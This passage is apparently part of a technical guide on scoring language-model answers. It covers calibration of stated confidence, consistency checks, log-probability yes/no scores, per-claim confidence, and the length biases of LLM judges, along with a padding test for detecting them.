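The simplest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is in an answer. The model generates this number as text, so answers given 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. A developer can check by grading a few hundred answers and calculating the share that were right at each stated confidence. If the model gives nearly every answer the same number, the scores can't be used to rank the answers, even if that number matches the model's overall accuracy.

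The numbers a model gives can also be inconsistent with each other, as the prices were in Ford and colleagues' experiment (2026). Stated confidences may not have the same fault, but a developer can easily check by asking, in separate requests, for the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong. The two should add up to 100%.

If the API returns log-probabilities for the model's own output, the developer can ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as the score, instead of asking the model to state a number. The answer is one token, so its length can't affect the score. However, OpenAI's tutorial notes that this probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct. In the tutorial's example, GPT-4o judged whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer two questions,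 both of which the article covered only partly. The model answered "False" for one and "True" for the other, each with a probability above 99%.

Length affects stated confidence less directly. If a ten-claim answer has one error, the model could reasonably output 90% because most of the claims are right, or a low number because the answer as a whole is wrong. Asking for a confidence in each claim separately removes this ambiguity.

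A judge model can instead compare two answers or rate each one against a reference answer. Santilli and colleagues (2025) found that a large language model judge was one of the two graders that agreed best with people. Large-scale judging is also becoming cheaper. OpenAI's Decisions API, available since October 2026, uses GPT-6 Luna to answer up to 400 questions in one request.

Judges also have length biases, and the direction depends on the task. AlpacaEval's judge tends to score longer answers higher, while the models that rated opinion statements for Boehmer and colleagues (2025) gave higher ratings to short, generic ones. The length bias of log-probabilities follows from arithmetic, but a developer who switches to a judge may have to measure the judge's bias.

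The filler test described earlier for log-probabilities also works for judges, and it needs only text. If padding an answer makes it win more often, the judge is biased towards length. Asking the judge to score correctness and detail separately, as Boehmer and colleagues did for agreement and specificity, can reduce this bias, but the developer should repeat the test on the combined score.
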